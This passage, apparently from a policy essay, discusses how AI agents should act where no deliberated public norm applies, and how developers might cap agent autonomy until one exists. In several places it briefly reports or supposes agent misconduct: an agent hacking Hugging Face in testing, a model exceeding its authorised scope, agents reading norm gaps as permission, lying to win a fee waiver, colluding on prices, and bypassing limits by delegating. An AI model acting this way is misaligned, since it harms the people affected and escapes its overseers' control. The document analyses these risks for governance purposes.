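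Suppose the lack of a norm does the same amount of harm every month. Waiting for a one-off forum and adoption then means 15 months of harm, by the figures in the table. A provisional norm that takes effect after two months and prevents half the harm reduces the total to the equivalent of 8.5 months. If it instead increases the harm by half, the total rises to 21.5. So when the possible gain and loss are equal, a fast round is worthwhile only if it helps more often than it hurts, before counting the cost of running it.

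The slow round restores the learning, and its participants consider the new ability itself. It also exposes model bias if participants start from the question rather than the provisional text. Organisers could test for anchoring by showing the text to only half of them. The slow round doesn't answer the objection about lack of consent, because agents will have followed the provisional norm for a year by then. That is a good reason to run the fast round with real people and use AI only to mediate.

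The slow round might also never happen, because a company content with the provisional norm has no reason to pay for it. The precautions suggested for yearly rounds, payment in advance and an expiry date for the new permission, would help here too. If a fast round can add safeguards but not remove any, a mistake would make agents slightly less convenient to use, and the company could easily undo it.

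Running both rounds would also show how often slow deliberation overturns the fast result, and for which kinds of norm, which nobody knows yet. If organisers compared each provisional text with the confirmed one, they would know after about ten pairs. Organisers could then reasonably confirm less often for the kinds of norm where the two texts nearly always agreed.

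## What an agent should do when no norm covers the situation

Even a provisional norm takes a month or two to reach agents, and long before then they will meet cases that nobody has deliberated about. An uncovered case is one that no norm in force addresses, or on which the norms in force conflict. The agent still has to do something in such a case, even if it only stops.

### Why every norm set has gaps

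Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every circumstance. Almost all real contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, extra clauses cost money to write, and courts can't verify some conditions the parties would like to include. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue that the goals people give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. They compare a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room with a person doing the same job. If a vase is in the way, the person walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because custom and law supply the missing terms. The robot has only its reward to guide it, so it knocks the vase over.

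Writing more norms will still leave some situations uncovered. An agent with 30 tools has 30³ = 27,000 possible sequences of three actions, and an agent with 60 tools has 216,000. Most of these sequences are harmless or pointless, but a forum with an agenda of three to six items can't search for the few that aren't. Gaps also take longer to fill than they do in business contracts. Two companies can accept some gaps in their contract because they can renegotiate by phone, whereas renegotiating with the public takes months.

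OpenAI doesn't expect its norms to be complete either. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings on difficult ones.

### Silence, conflict and misfit

A situation is not covered if no norm mentions an action the agent could take. For example, an agent might discover that it can resell its user's unused concert ticket when people have only discussed agents buying tickets.

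Two norms conflict when both apply and an agent can't follow both. Suppose an agent phones a clinic. One norm requires it to disclose whom it is acting for, and another forbids it to reveal that its user is ill. Developers can remove many conflicts by ranking their norms. In its Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction a level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones. It told its models to default to inaction if two principles at the top level conflict. But a ranking doesn't help with two norms of equal rank that came out of the same deliberation.

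A norm's wording can also cover a case that its purpose does not. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Model Spec that OpenAI published on 29 October 2026. An agent has permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below 5,000 dollars without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the agent must stop, even though the permission literally covers the payment, because the user was thinking of routine bills and changed bank details are a common sign of fraud. A rule about payments can also miss a case it was meant to cover, such as a free trial that turns into a paid subscription after 30 days, because the user pays nothing on the day the agent signs up.

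Misfits are the easiest of these cases to miss because the norm seems to apply clearly. They count as uncovered because following the norm's wording and following the reason behind it would lead to different actions.

Regulators have also started to pay attention to gaps. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* is a checklist for developers of general-purpose AI. One item is whether a specification contains every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. A ban on helping to build biological weapons, for instance, leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them. Another item is whether the specification states how the model should manage significant conflicts.

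### Noticing the gap

An agent can't handle a gap in its norms that it hasn't noticed. Developers can search for gaps before they release a model, and the agent or the software around it can check for them during a task.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a large search of the first kind in *Stress-Testing Model Specs*. They began with more than 3,000 values that an earlier Anthropic study had found in Claude's real conversations. They paired these values and had language models write requests for which no answer could fully satisfy both. In some versions, the user leaned towards one of the two. They sent the requests, more than 300,000 in all, to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored how strongly each response favoured each value and treated a wide spread of scores as disagreement. The models disagreed significantly on more than 70,000 requests.

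Models from different companies may disagree simply because the companies want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at five OpenAI models that are all covered by the same Model Spec. It was 5 to 13 times as common for all five to violate the Spec on requests with high disagreement. Sometimes two of the Spec's principles contradicted each other, so any answer violated one of them. The AI models that judged compliance agreed with one another only moderately, which suggests that parts of the Spec were ambiguous.

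The researchers designed the requests to force a conflict, so the 70,000 cases don't show how often gaps come up in ordinary use. They also tested what models write in a chat, and an agent's actions may differ from its answers. Still, the method costs less than a forum, and a company could use it to test a draft norm before any agent follows it.

The same signal could work during a task. Before a high-stakes action, the software around the agent could ask several models what the norms require and treat disagreement among them as a sign of a probable gap in the norms. But this fails when all the models overlook the same gap. For example, if their answers all treat a lower price as always welcome to users, none of them will flag an agent that starts to haggle.

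A list of the kinds of action covered in the organisers' last briefing would catch some of those cases, because the software could flag any other kind without interpreting anything. To catch cases where a norm exists but doesn't fit, its writers could record what it assumes, such as that bank details haven't changed, and the software could check those assumptions each time it applies the norm.

False alarms limit how sensitive any of these checks can be. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and no norm covers 1% of them. A check that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other actions produces 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. More than two thirds of the alarms are false, so users will soon stop reading them.

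The agent doing a task is a poor judge of whether a norm applies, because it can finish the task by treating a gap in the norms as permission. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply to the case at hand. A model that isn't working on the task could judge more reliably whether a norm applies.

### Five ways to respond

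The simplest response is to stop and ask. The agent describes what it has found, lists the options, and states what it will do if nobody answers by a certain time. The person responsible then decides, so the agent doesn't need to work out what people value. But users stop reading prompts carefully when they get too many, and they may be asleep when one arrives. Stopping can also do harm, for instance by leaving the user uninsured if the agent has cancelled an old policy but hasn't yet bought the new one. And users can consent only for themselves. A user can agree to pay a cancellation fee, but can't agree on behalf of three restaurants that each will hold a table for the same dinner.

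An agent can also take only limited steps that somebody can undo. Let *q* be the chance that the user would object, *u* the cost of undoing the step, and *w* the cost of waiting for an answer. Acting first is cheaper when

q × u < w

Suppose an agent books a hotel room without asking first, and there is a 20% chance that the user will object. If cancelling costs 10 dollars, acting first costs 2 dollars on average, which is worthwhile if the price is likely to rise by 15 dollars overnight. If the room is non-refundable and costs 400 dollars, acting first costs 80 dollars on average and the agent should wait. Acting first only when the expected loss is small keeps work moving and limits the damage from a wrong guess, but it fails when the agent misjudges what it can undo. The user can cancel an order, but the shop still has to restock the goods, and an agent cannot take back a buyer's budget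 after telling the seller.

Judges often decide a new case by following the most similar old one. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a similar approach for AI. Their process starts with a set of real questions that people might ask an AI system. Experts in the field identify which features of a case matter, a language model generates variations that nobody has asked about yet, and members of the public judge the cases, which can then serve as precedents. People often find a specific case easier to judge than an abstract principle, and precedents give an agent more specific guidance than the word "care". But it is difficult to decide which old case is most similar, because that depends on which features matter most. And when agents gain a kind of action that nobody has judged, even the most similar case may be very different.

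Alternatively, the agent can ask what the norm is for and do what serves that purpose. Lawyers have argued for centuries about how far judges should look past the wording of a statute, and have developed conventions to keep interpretation consistent. For example, if a law mentions "flights, trains and other bookings", a judge will usually read "other bookings" as covering similar things, such as ferries, and not an appointment with a surgeon. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to AI. The researchers rewrote rules that a panel of AI interpreters had understood in different ways, and separately gave the interpreters instructions on how to read a rule. Both changes made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations.

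Consistent judgments can still be wrong, because a whole panel can misread what people wanted. Legal systems let people appeal a judge's interpretation, but the companies that train AI models have no comparable safeguard, as He and colleagues point out. An agent also needs to know a norm's purpose before it can apply that purpose, and for the approval norm it would have to guess whether the purpose is safety or user control.

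The most ambitious response is to estimate what everyone affected would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this in *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Contractualism is the view in moral philosophy that an action is right if it follows principles that people could agree to under suitable conditions. Reaching real agreement each time would be far too slow, so they want agents to approximate it and to spend more effort where a mistake would matter more. For a familiar, low-stakes choice, the agent follows an existing rule, because rules usually reflect what people have already agreed on. For an unusual or serious choice, it works out what each party would gain and lose and what they would settle on if they could negotiate. Of the five responses, this one takes the most account of people other than the agent's user. But those people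 never actually agree to anything, and the agent can easily conclude that they would accept whatever lets it finish the task.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, try to give agents a better basis for such estimates. They argue that a plain list of preferences records what people chose but not why. If a user ranks one flight above another, the ranking doesn't show whether the user cares about the price or about getting home for dinner, so it doesn't help the agent judge a third kind of flight. They also criticise written norm sets such as the Model Spec, which they say need constant patching when vague principles fail in new contexts. They want developers to represent values together with the reasons behind them, so that an agent can apply a value in a new situation and people can trace the decision back to something they endorsed.

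When no norm covers a situation, an agent could work from the reasons behind existing norms. This would suit deliberated norms, because deliberation produces reasons as well as votes. But Edelman and colleagues describe their own approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also want societies to renegotiate norms faster, since democratic feedback and regulation can take years or decades. A norm with good reasons attached would stay usable for longer between rounds of deliberation, but an agent could stretch those reasons to justify something nobody would have accepted.

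### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both combine several of these responses. OpenAI added principles for agents in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an agent should act like a consultant with an agreed scope of work. It needs the user's explicit or implicit agreement on which actions, subgoals and costs are acceptable. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that the model should weigh these considerations against finishing the task quickly and effectively, because no mechanical rule would work everywhere.

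OpenAI revised this guidance on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes at length a part of the new text that warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in the cases its users didn't anticipate. The other is privately deciding what somebody "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgment with the model's own. OpenAI instead wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and help the user think, without treating its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made.

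Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports a milder example from the Spec. A model comparing job offers may assume that a user who earlier said they wanted predictable hours still does, as long as it shows the assumption and lets the user correct it. An agent could handle many small gaps the same way, by making a sensible guess and showing it where the user will see it.

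The revision also lets users and developers override the guidance on side effects with an explicit instruction. The guidance used to be a root-level principle, which they can't override, and is now a user-level one. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, regrets the change, although according to an AI model he consulted, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. The change may matter for deliberated norms, because side effects often fall on people other than the user. Other parts of the Spec still restrict serious harm, but they offer less protection against minor harms, such as a restaurant losing a table.

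CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* connects the revision to the scrutiny OpenAI received after one of its autonomous agents hacked the company Hugging Face during testing. Better guidance for situations that no rule covers might not have prevented the hack, since an agent can also break a clear rule. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

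Anthropic relies more on interpretation. In its January 2026 constitution, it acknowledges that the document leaves many questions open and asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given the text, Anthropic's explanations and Claude's understanding of the company's broader intentions. This is close to applying a norm's purpose, but Anthropic limits it with a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour. If Claude thinks it should depart from what the people it works for want, it should raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer wastes a lot of time, Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to put the question to a human, make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime.

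### Deference or judgment

Mowshowitz sees a growing contrast between the two documents, with OpenAI giving its models principles of action and Anthropic emphasising character. The underlying dispute is about how much an agent should rely on its own judgment when its instructions don't cover a situation.

The best argument for deference is that better reasoning can't determine which trade-offs people ought to accept. OpenAI makes this argument by contrasting ethics with mathematics, where intelligence can often replace detailed rules because there is a right answer. If a model's only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would set every boundary itself, and people would have no text to dispute. The argument is stronger for deliberated norms, because the people who took part in a forum gave their views on certain questions and didn't authorise an agent to answer the others for them.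 Scale is another reason to defer, because a widely used model that misjudges an unusual case could repeat the mistake for a million users before anyone notices, whereas a clerk would make it once.

On the other side, an agent can't defer to an instruction that doesn't exist. When the norms are silent, it exercises judgment whether it acts, waits or asks, and a developer that denies this makes the judgment harder to see. Anthropic also worries that training a model on narrow rules may teach it the wrong general lesson. If it trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. Whether models generalise this way is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from rule to rule.

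The two companies disagree less about agents' behaviour than these arguments suggest. Both want the agent to voice its objections, and neither wants it to override people because it thinks it knows better. The disagreement matters most when nobody is available to answer and waiting has serious consequences. No study has yet compared how agents that defer and agents that use their own judgment do in such cases. The examples in the new Model Spec don't settle which approach is better either. Mowshowitz complains that many of them have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

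A reasonable compromise is to let agents use their own judgment to do less than they have permission for, but not more. For example, an agent that suspects fraud may hold back a payment without anyone's approval, but it has to ask before spending more than it was allowed, even if it thinks its user would be happy with that. OpenAI's examples mostly follow this pattern. In one reported by Clubic, an agent booking a business trip to London with an agreed budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline may not exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user.

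The objection to this compromise is that doing less isn't always safe. Holding a payment can lead to a late fee or a cancelled insurance policy, and an agent that suspects fraud too readily isn't useful. The agent should therefore tell the user immediately when it holds something back, and its developer should count these cases as possible errors too. The compromise still seems right for deliberated norms, because an unnecessary pause is usually easier to correct than an action that nobody approved.

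### A purchase that turns into a negotiation

Suppose a user has approved buying a washing machine for 600 dollars and gone to bed. At the checkout, the shop's sales agent offers the user's agent a 60-dollar discount if the user gives up free returns and joins the shop's mailing list. Agents acting for other buyers propose that they all refuse to pay more than 500 dollars. Both offers expire in an hour. The norm "Ask for approval before finalising an action" covers the purchase at 600 dollars, but no forum has discussed bargaining between agents.

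If the agent stops to ask, the offers will expire while the user is asleep. The agent can then buy the washing machine at the approved price, so the user loses at most the discount. That is tolerable once, but if every purchase involves haggling, the user will soon tire of the questions. A better question would also cover future purchases, such as whether the agent may ever trade away a right of return. But the user's answer wouldn't settle what to do about the group proposal, which also affects the shop and its other customers.

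The agent could make a little more progress by taking limited, reversible steps. It could ask the shop to hold the offer until morning, or ask whether the same discount is available with the returns policy unchanged, since neither request commits the user to anything. The agent shouldn't reveal that the user has already approved 600 dollars, because the shop would then have no reason to offer a discount, and the agent can't take the information back.

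The agent needs precedents to follow the nearest decided case. For example, people might have decided that an agent may use a coupon without asking but must ask before switching to a cheaper seller with a worse returns policy.

| Feature | The shop's new offer | Using a coupon (allowed) | Switching sellers (ask first) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same seller | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lower price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
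| User gives up a right | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seller gets new personal data | Yes | No | Yes |

The offer shares two features with using a coupon and three with switching sellers, so if all features count equally, the agent should ask first. But if staying with the same seller counts three times as much as any other feature, using a coupon scores four and switching sellers scores three, so the agent may accept. Whoever sets the weights decides the case, which is a good reason to ask the public about the weights as well as the cases. Neither precedent helps much with the group proposal.

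The agent can use the purpose of the approval norm to decide only if it knows what that purpose is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user will want to return the machine, and would then lose the whole 540 dollars. Giving up free returns costs 27 dollars on average and saves 60. If people wanted approval in order to prevent losses, the agent should probably accept the offer, at least if the mailing list is only a minor nuisance. If they wanted to make such decisions themselves, the agent should ask, however good the deal is. Whether the agent may lie is easier to settle. In another of OpenAI's examples that Clubic describes, an agent trying to get a 150-dollar airline fee waived may not invent a death in the family, even though the user told it to try everything. Likewise, an agent haggling over a washing machine shouldn't invent a rival offer.

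Estimating what people would agree to is most useful for the group proposal. The participating buyers would gladly pay 500 dollars. But if the shop sells 100 machines, 40 of them to buyers whose agents have joined the group, it loses 100 dollars on each of those 40, or 4,000 dollars in total. If it can recover this from the other 60 customers, each of them pays about 67 dollars more. Those customers would be unlikely to agree to the arrangement, and so would the shop. Competition among shops might prevent the price rise, and some people would see the group as a fair response to a powerful seller. An agent can't resolve that disagreement at two in the morning. The arrangement might also violate competition law, depending on the country.

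The agent should combine the responses. It should ask the shop for the discount with every other term unchanged and accept if the shop agrees, because the user has already approved the same machine from the same seller at a higher price. If the shop refuses and won't hold the offer, the agent should buy the machine for 600 dollars as approved and tell the user about the offer in the morning. It should decline to join the other buyers and shouldn't let another agent join on its behalf. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's models are instructed in the revised Spec not to get around restrictions by delegating. This approach may cost the user an extra 60 dollars, which is a modest amount to pay for leaving a new question open until people have discussed it.

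### From a logged case to a new norm

An agent's action in a case that no norm covers shouldn't by itself count as a precedent. If agents copied each other's guesses, those guesses would gradually become the norms, in place of ones the public had deliberated on. Someone has to collect these cases, decide what agents should do for now, and ask the public what the norm should be.

The agent should log each uncovered case when it happens. A useful record contains the version of the norms in force, the options the agent considered, what it did and why, and who might have been affected. The developer should remove personal details before anyone outside the company reads it. Logs contain only the gaps that agents noticed, so an auditor should also examine a random sample of unlogged actions. If a sample of 300 includes no uncovered case, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1%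 of the unlogged actions are uncovered. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, that could still mean almost 100 missed cases a day, so high-stakes actions need a larger sample of their own.

The next step is an interim ruling, a temporary norm that covers the case until people have deliberated. For the washing machine, it might read as follows:

- Agents may accept a lower price for an approved purchase if every other term stays the same.
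- They must ask before giving up any right or sharing personal data in exchange for a discount.
- They may not agree with other buyers' agents on a maximum price.

A company can write an interim ruling in a day and add it to its agents' instructions. OpenAI already updates the Model Spec using edge cases from public feedback and internal testing. Anyone at the company can propose a change, but a broad group of its own staff gives final approval. For a deliberated norm set, a small panel of former forum participants could review each interim ruling within a week or two, and the company could publish their view with it.

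The expiry date should fall soon after the next scheduled round of deliberation. If that round doesn't happen, the permission to accept discounts should lapse while the two restrictions stay in force, which gives the company a reason to hold the round.

Not every case can go before the public. If 100,000 agents take 300 actions a day each, and one action in 100,000 is uncovered, there will be 300 cases a day and about 110,000 a year. Many will be near-duplicates, but even 40 distinct types would be far too many for an agenda of three to six items. Organisers could rank the types by

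n × h × r

where *n* is how often the case occurs each year, *h* is the harm if the interim ruling is wrong, and *r* is the chance that people would overturn it. Suppose bargaining comes up 5,000 times, a wrong ruling costs 20 dollars each time, and there is a 30% chance that people would reject the ruling. Its score is 30,000. A medical question that arises only 50 times, with a harm of 10,000 dollars and a 20% chance of rejection, scores 100,000 and should come first. These inputs are rough guesses, and the company shouldn't be the only one making them, because it could keep an awkward question off the agenda by calling it rare. The panel that reviews interim rulings could choose one item itself, whatever its score.

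When a case reaches a forum, participants should see what agents actually did and who gained or lost, then decide whether to keep, change or drop the interim ruling. Organisers should record the participants' reasons. If people reject the buyers' group because it raises prices for everyone else, an agent can apply that reason to arrangements nobody has described yet. If they reject it only because users hadn't agreed to take part, asking users first would resolve the objection.

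## Holding new capabilities back until norms exist for them

An interim ruling lets agents do something new before the public has considered it. A developer could instead hold the capability back by slowing development, by delaying the release of a finished model, or by releasing the model but requiring a person's involvement wherever the norms don't yet cover what the agent does.

### What each kind of waiting achieves

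Slowing development narrows the gap between agents and norms as much as speeding up consultation. If time horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, they would grow 2.5-fold during the 10.5-month adoption delay of a one-off forum, compared with 6.2-fold now. Halving the delay would have the same effect. But a single postponement helps only once. If a company starts training a model six weeks late, there are six more weeks to update the norms, and then the gap grows as fast as before.

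If a company delays a release, its staff can still use the model, and organisers can brief a forum on a finished agent instead of a forecast. Elon Musk prefers this option. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them doesn't protect anyone from agents inside the company, though, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during testing.

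Limiting autonomy withholds the least. Customers get the new capability, but the agent can't use it unsupervised. This is possible because, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue, how much an agent does without its user is a design decision, separate from how capable it is. They define five levels by the role that the user plays:

| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
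| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and acts only when the user tells it to or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the task, asking the user for preferences and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or when a consequential action needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Decides everything, while the user can only read the log or switch it off |

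The same model with the same tools can work at any of these levels. If a user requests a report, a Level 3 agent might ask what format the user wants, while a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised all day and do little harm. A sensible limit therefore sets a level of autonomy for each kind of action, because a single level for the whole agent would be too strict for calculations or too loose for payments.

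Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or METR, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays within that level, and the body would run its own private tests. The certificate would lapse if the agent's model, tools or environment changed, although renewal could be quick after a minor change. They don't link the certificates to public norms, but the certifying body could set the level according to what the norms cover.

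### Applying a cap to the approval norm

A developer could cap its agents' autonomy in four steps:

1. List every kind of action the agent can take, and mark those that the participants' briefing described and for which the norm gives a clear instruction. An outsider should check the list, because the developer can release more by reading an old norm broadly.
2. For each kind of action, set the highest level at which the agent can still follow the norm. Where no norm applies, set Level 1.
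3. Build the caps into the software, so that a tool won't run above its level.
4. Put the uncovered actions to the public, then raise, keep or lower each cap according to the result.

"Ask for approval before finalising an action" fits Level 4 well. It rules out Level 5, where the user has no way to approve anything. For a household agent, the caps might look like this:

| Kind of action | What the public has considered | Cap until the next round |
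| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting files, drafting replies | Participants favoured agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks | Level 4 |
| Paying for goods | Participants were more open to this with safeguards such as approval | Level 4, with approval of each payment |
| Bargaining with a shop's agent | Nothing | Level 1: the agent drafts offers and the user sends them |
| Hiring another company's agent | Nothing | Level 1: the agent suggests one and the user hires it |

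The last two rows are set at Level 1 because at Levels 2 and 3 an agent already does part of the work without approval for each step. In a negotiation, one unapproved step could reveal the user's budget.

Level 4 is the weak point because it protects people only if they read what they approve. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at this level. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted dangerous command, so they acted more like Level 5 observers. A developer could allow Level 4 for up to, say, 20 requests a day. Above that, the agent would submit a plan for the user to review, as at Level 3, because users seem to read plans more carefully than single requests.

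Caps also become more disruptive as tasks get longer. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions aren't covered by any norm, and these actions are spread randomly across its tasks. A task of 20 actions then has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a task of 100 actions has a 63% chance. Users who barely notice the caps this year could find most of their tasks interrupted next year. These interruptions would give the company a good reason to hold a round, but would also tempt it to claim that the old norms cover more than they do.

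### Who wants a slower pace

Most of the public argument is about slowing development. In July 2026, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for a deliberate pace in developing the most capable models. By September, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on Washington to back an international slowdown, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay co-written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

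Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which asks companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training. He proposes independent evaluators with employee-like access, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. His main reason is safety, particularly now that AI helps build its successors. But he adds that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would give "more time for the necessary public deliberations".

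Landemore and Tang doubt that the companies can manage this by agreement. They compare it to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects somebody else to leave will settle for the hare. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing on.

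A made-up example shows how much trust this takes. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth nothing. With one rival, a company should slow down if it is more than 40% sure that the rival will too. With four rivals who decide independently, it has to be about 80% sure of each one, because 0.8⁴ is roughly 0.4.

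On this view, the remedy is assurance, which requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators whom the companies bring in and who apply the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

A global assembly of 100 people, chosen by lot in 2021, isn't an encouraging precedent. Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) reports that its declaration on the planet's future reached a UN climate conference but had no effect, and blames the politicians who ignored it. Permanent assemblies are limited too, because elected politicians still decide whether to adopt their proposals (Internazionale, *Prove pratiche di democrazia*, 2026). Landemore and Tang's assembly would have credibility from its first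 day, but it could decide how fast new capabilities are released only if companies or governments agreed to follow it.

The leaders of the two governments that matter most have rejected slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused to do so, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Both objections concern the race to build better models. A company that caps its agents' autonomy can keep training better models, so it doesn't need either government's agreement.

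Others think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says even the safety standard that Anthropic wants its rivals to match is woefully inadequate.

### What developers held back in 2026

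Developers have shown that they can delay training and releases. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This problem is related to agent norms, but a new norm wouldn't have helped, because the model was overstepping limits it already had.

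Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It moved pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't satisfactory by then. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and did not give its own staff full use of one advanced model. Smaller-scale research continued.

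Neither company gave a lack of public norms as a reason. The delays were also short compared with public deliberation. Six weeks is about a tenth of the 15 months that a one-off forum and adoption take together. Shortly before the announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so even halving the pace would only have returned the company to its earlier speed. The events of 2026 show that developers can hold a model back for weeks when they see a danger to themselves or others, but they are weak evidence that a developer would wait a year for a citizens' forum.

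A legal waiting period could make some delays routine. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but outlines legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait of its own. A fast provisional round of deliberation could put a norm in force in under two months, just within a 60-day wait. But the proposed wait restricts only the development of successors, so a company could sell agents based on the new model in the meantime. To give norms time to catch up, the law would also have to restrict customers' unsupervised use of those agents.

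### If competitors don't wait

A company that holds back a popular feature may lose customers to one that doesn't. According to ABC News, Amodei says the leading American developers are usually at most a few months apart, and usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waited 15 months to release a model could therefore lose its whole lead.

A cap costs much less, because the company still sells the new model and loses only the customers who insist on unsupervised use, though there may be many of them. Certificates could reduce the incentive to skip the public round. In Feng and colleagues' design, other agents and developers can read an agent's certificate, so a bank could refuse unsupervised payments from agents without one. This wouldn't work for actions that need nobody else's cooperation, such as deleting a user's files.

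### The benefits people lose while they wait

Amodei illustrates the harm of delay with the death of his father from a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a serious argument against slowing research, but a weaker one against capping household agents, because researchers can still use the model and users can still get a result by approving it.

Small losses of time do add up, though. If a cap takes two minutes a day from each of a million users, they lose about 33,000 hours a day, or 15 million hours over 15 months. If a provisional norm replaces the cap after two months, the loss falls to about 2 million hours. Feng and colleagues also point out that users supervising an agent may introduce errors it would have avoided when the information is too complex for them to follow. When no norm covers an action, a developer should therefore cap it only if it could do real harm,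 and let the agent handle trivial actions, provided it keeps a log.

### Judging something nobody has used

The most difficult objection is that people can't deliberate well about a capability they have never tried. In Meta's chatbot forum, non-users were warier than users. If a company withholds an agent until the public approves it, nobody deliberating about the agent will have used it.

A capped release partly avoids this problem, since people get to know the capability under supervision before deciding whether to allow more. But watching an agent draft offers isn't the same as letting it bargain overnight, so a small trial at the higher level should come before the round. No published forum seems to have worked this way, but the design is simple. Organisers would recruit 500 people at random and give half of them an agent that bargains on its own for six weeks, with a low spending limit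 and a promise to refund losses. The two halves would then deliberate, first separately and later together. If their views differed by more than about nine percentage points before they met, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance and would show how much experience changes people's views.

Random recruitment matters because volunteers would mostly be enthusiasts. Organisers should also invite people who had to deal with other people's agents, such as shopkeepers, because users may notice what they save without seeing who loses as a result.

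A trial this small would probably miss rare accidents. If 250 agents each take ten actions a day for six weeks, they take 105,000 actions, so a harm that occurs once in a million actions has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The trial would also miss effects that depend on many agents acting at once, such as restaurants full of duplicate bookings. Running it in one small town, where a few hundred agents would be a noticeable share of the customers, could reveal some of those effects, but the participants would no longer represent the whole country.

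## Recording versions of the norms

After people have tried a capability and deliberated about it, the company publishes a new norm. Whoever decides a year later whether that norm still fits will need to know who asked for it, what agents could do at the time and which norm it replaced. The norm's text alone doesn't include this information, so a version consists of a dated, fixed text of the norm set and a record of what it changed and why.

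### What a record contains

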